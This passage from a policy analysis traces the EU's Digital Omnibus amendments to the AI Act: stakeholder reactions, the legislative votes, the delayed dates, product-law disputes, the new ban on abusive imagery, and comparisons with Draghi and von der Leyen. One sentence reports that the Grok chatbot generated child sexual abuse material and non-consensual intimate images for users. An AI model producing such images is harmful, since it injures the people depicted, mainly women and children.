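Think tanks gave the proposal a mixed reception. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe found the longer timetable reasonable but questioned whether the Commission had an overall digital strategy. Bertin Martens of Bruegel thought that writing guidelines for the Act took too long and favoured established companies.

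Consumer and rights groups opposed much of the proposal. Shortly before its publication, civil society organisations and trade unions had called on the Commission to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act or the GDPR. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay and to most of the other main changes, which it said went far beyond "targeted modification". Joshua Franco, a researcher at Amnesty International, warned in November that the proposal would leave people even less protected from harmful systems because it weakened already weak transparency requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". That description is too strong for the AI Act amendments alone, which left most of the high-risk duties in place.

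The critics were more convincing on registration. If a company wrongly decides that its hiring software is exempt, an entry in a public database gives outsiders a chance to notice. Without one, an authority would have to find out that the software exists before it could ask for the company's reasons. The Commission considered registration a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. But by its own estimate, ending the requirement would save at most €148,500 a year across the EU, or about €100 for each company affected. In February 2026 civil society groups wrote to the EU's legislators asking them to restore the requirement.

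The EU's data protection authorities agreed with them on this point. In January 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion. They supported the aim of fixing the Act's implementation problems, but opposed ending registration and weakening the AI training duty, and wanted strict limits on using sensitive data to correct bias. They also supported an EU-level sandbox, provided data protection authorities were involved. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, they were concerned that the AI Office's new powers could interfere with independent supervision of the AI that EU institutions use.

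## How the delay became law, and what followed in 2026

The Council and the European Parliament had to pass the omnibus before 2 August 2026. Otherwise, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started to apply that day without any harmonised standards for companies to follow. The delay took effect six days before that deadline.

### From the first positions to the Official Journal

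The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament's committees for the internal market and civil liberties adopted theirs on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

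The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) expected a deal at a meeting on 28 April. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) noted that the negotiators failed to agree that month. They reached a deal only in the early hours of 7 May. The two committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026).

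The full Parliament passed the law on 16 June. The European Parliament recorded 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, much weaker support than in March. The Council approved the law on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and it entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliamentary Research Service dates the adoption to 29 May, but that can't be right, because neither institution had held its final vote by then. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the dates of the votes and the signature.

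### Why the dates are fixed

The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it confirmed that standards and guidance were ready. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), reports that both the Council and Parliament rejected that mechanism. The parliamentary committees said they wanted fixed dates for predictability and legal certainty, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*.

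| Obligation | Old date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Rules for product-embedded high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| At least one AI sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Machine-readable marking of AI output, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

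The maker of the CV-screening tool has known its deadline since July 2026. Under the Commission's proposal, it might have learned the date only six months ahead. Lawmakers kept the exemption for systems already on the market, and the maker also knows when it must sell its first copy to qualify. Systems meant for public authorities benefit less from the exemption, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

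Because the dates are fixed, the rules will start even if the standards are still missing. The lawmakers wrote in the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, that the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time", but the start date won't change if it doesn't. They also chose the latest dates in the Commission's proposal, so job applicants would have to wait until December 2027 for the Act's protection even if the standards were finished early.

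### The dispute over AI in regulated products

The two institutions disagreed about AI systems built into products. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, must meet the Act's high-risk requirements as well as those in the product law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products covered by Section B, such as aircraft. The EU is supposed to write similar AI requirements into the laws for those products over time.

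Parliament wanted to move every law in Section A to Section B, while the Council wanted a narrower change. Parliament argued that the requirements were duplicative. The maker of surgical software, for example, already has to convince a notified body that its device is safe, and a second set of requirements means more paperwork. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member who was one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the EU should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products".

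The case against the move is that a general product law may not cover the ways AI in particular fails. The recitals mention bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and describe the AI Act as complementing the product laws without duplicating them. Moving all the laws at once could also have left gaps until the Commission updated each one. Parliament accepted that gaps were possible and wanted the Commission to fill them.

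The final deal moved only machinery out of Section A. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law. These must provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028. For the products that stay in Section A, the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where the product law already protects people equally well. Parliament or the Council can block such a decision within three months.

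The lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether many AI systems built into products are high-risk. Software that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts if its failure would not endanger anyone. For example, lift software that predicts demand to shorten waiting times would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, but software that detects a person in the doorway would still be covered.

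### What the lawmakers added and what they left alone

The main addition was a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission had not proposed the ban, but both institutions had included a version in their March positions. Wójtowicz (2026), in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, called it a direct response to the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that generated such images for users of the social network X.

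The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider may not sell a system that is intended for making such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make such images.

The lawmakers undid or softened several of the Commission's proposals. A provider that considers its Annex III system exempt must still register it in the EU database, as rights groups and the data protection authorities had asked, though with less information. Companies may process sensitive data to correct bias only where this is "strictly necessary", a stricter test than the Commission had proposed. They must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure any particular level of it.

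Smaller companies got most of what the Commission had offered, including a simplified quality management system for all small and medium-sized firms.

The omnibus did not delay the existing bans or the rules for general-purpose models. According to the law firm Cooley, since 2 August 2026 new chatbots have had to tell users that they are machines, and the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, also took effect on schedule.

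### The law compared with Draghi's call

In the June debate, Kokalari told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Her words were close to Draghi's, but the law includes only part of what he wanted.

Draghi had not said how long the pause should last. The law delays the rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for those embedded in products, less than the two years the chief executives had asked for in July 2025.

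Draghi wanted the pause to last until the drawbacks were better understood. Under the law, the rules for stand-alone systems will start in December 2027 whether or not that has happened, and delaying them further would take another amendment. So unlike the pause Draghi proposed, the delay cannot become permanent by default.

The lawmakers did not order a study of the drawbacks either. They justified the delay by saying that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance more expensive than expected. Those reasons concern poor preparation and don't establish whether the rules themselves are too strict. The AI Act already required the Commission to report by 2 August 2029 on how the whole law is working, and the omnibus did not change that date. By then the stand-alone rules should have applied for 20 months, so the Commission may have real effects to measure, but Draghi wanted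 the review before the rules started.

The "digital fitness check" is closer to what Draghi had in mind. The Commission opened this review alongside the omnibus in November 2025 to examine how the EU's digital laws work together and affect competitiveness, and it invited comments until 11 March 2026. The review could usefully identify overlaps between the AI Act and other laws, but it covers all EU digital law and can't measure the effects of high-risk rules that do not yet apply.

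The law differs most from Draghi's proposal on ex post assessment. He wanted authorities to judge AI mainly by its behaviour in use, but the law keeps the conformity assessment before sale. It also makes the AI Office responsible for some of these assessments. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the Act requires an outside check, the AI Office must have a notified body do it before the system goes on sale.

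The law strengthens enforcement after sale. The AI Office can now inspect premises, demand access to the systems it supervises, and impose fines if it finds that one of them breaks the rules. Draghi might welcome these powers, but they add to the checks before sale rather than replace them. The narrower definition of a safety component probably comes closer to what he wanted, since it removes some products from the high-risk checks altogether.

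### Preparations since the delay

The European Parliamentary Research Service reported in October 2026 that only one harmonised standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, had come out. It was published that month, and the rest were still in development. The standards bodies had about 14 months to finish them before the stand-alone rules start. The first standard should help the maker of the CV tool set up its internal procedures, but the company also needs to know how to check its training data for bias and how accurate the ranking has to be.

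National authorities were also set up late. The original deadline for naming them was August 2025, but in July 2026 the lawmakers still cited the authorities' "delayed establishment" as a reason for moving the dates.

The EU database of high-risk systems will not open until the second half of 2027, according to Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. He also pointed out that the omnibus postponed the main high-risk duties but not the separate article on registration, which could mean that companies had to register by 2 August 2026 in a database that did not exist. The gap is awkward in a law meant to reduce uncertainty, but that reading is probably wrong. The omnibus also postponed the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so the registration duty has little to apply to before December 2027.

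The regulation requires the Commission to publish guidelines for makers of product-embedded systems by 1 August 2027, a year before their rules start. By 2 September 2027, it must also issue guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale. That leaves providers of stand-alone systems only three months to use the guidance before their rules start.

Testing bodies could be another bottleneck. Under certain conditions, those that already check products such as medical devices can also assess the AI inside them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI embedded in products apply. After that, the bodies seem to need a designation under the AI Act itself, so the risk of a bottleneck depends largely on how many apply in time.

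### Verdicts on the law

Banks use AI to score borrowers, which is a high-risk use, and *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported in June that they were relieved by the delay. The transparency rules for their chatbots still started in August. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) warned companies not to wait, because the duties remain and take a long time to prepare for.

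The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo was disappointed for almost the opposite reason to the rights groups. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argued that the AI Act's main faults are in its design and that the EU had postponed the deadlines without fixing most of those faults. She thinks a single standard cannot serve fields as different as healthcare and policing, because one that works in healthcare may mean little in policing. She also points to a shortage of notified bodies able to assess a product under several laws at once. In her view, a company that could not comply in 2026 because there was no standard might still be waiting for one when the new deadline arrives.

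Raposo is right that the delay does not change the content of most duties, but she is too hard on the omnibus when she calls its changes "more cosmetic than real". The machinery change, the narrower definition of a safety component and the simpler procedures for small firms are all substantive. The lawmakers also asked for standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of individual product laws. These might answer part of her complaint about general standards, but nobody has written them yet. A delay is also a sensible response to late standards, provided they arrive.

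Wójtowicz, writing for the Polish Institute of International Affairs, thought the law went too far. She objected that the EU had revised rules before they applied and without a full impact assessment. She also expected large American AI companies, which she said had lobbied hardest for the changes, to benefit most, while European firms lost predictable rules in which they had already invested.

Her criticism of the missing assessment is well founded. Her claim about who benefits is weaker, because she gives no figures for who sells high-risk systems in Europe. The heads of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral had also asked for a longer delay than the one they got. Still, a company that prepared early for August 2026 gets little reward for it, because its competitors have 16 more months to sell tools without the same checks.

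Rights groups objected to the whole deregulatory effort. Wójtowicz cites a letter in which 130 non-governmental organisations called the omnibus project the largest dismantling of basic digital rights in EU history. The final AI law is milder than that description suggests, since it restored the registration duty and added a ban that protects mainly women and children. But the delay leaves people with less protection. Until December 2027, a company can sell a new hiring tool without the Act's tests for bias, and a rejected applicant has no right under the Act to an explanation. Other laws, including those against discrimination, still apply.

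### Von der Leyen's speech on frontier AI

In her annual State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, a year to the day after Draghi's speech, von der Leyen said that the Commission's economic plan followed "the logic of the Draghi and Letta reports". But much of what she said about AI concerned its dangers. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a plan to bring together the main frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, to discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier".

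*What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that von der Leyen warned of hacking on a new scale and of models that improve themselves, and noted that leading chief executives were calling for a slowdown. She also called the AI Act a crucial part of the guardrails. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found this ironic, because the Commission had just worked with the technology industry to loosen the EU's digital rules.

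The contrast is smaller than it looks, because frontier models fall under the Act's general-purpose chapter, which the omnibus did not delay and Draghi had not asked to pause. Someone could consistently want stricter control of the most powerful models and more time for the makers of hiring software. Vranken's criticism is stronger as a point about the Commission's general direction. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, was more specific, saying that Brussels still lacked clear red lines and independent evaluation of the most powerful systems.

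Von der Leyen also saw Europe's position in AI differently from Draghi, who had cited the small number of European foundation models as evidence that the EU was behind. She said Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it, and promised AI initiatives in sectors such as health, transport and advanced manufacturing. This approach makes the high-risk rules more important to the EU's plans, especially in health, because the omnibus left medical devices directly under the AI Act.
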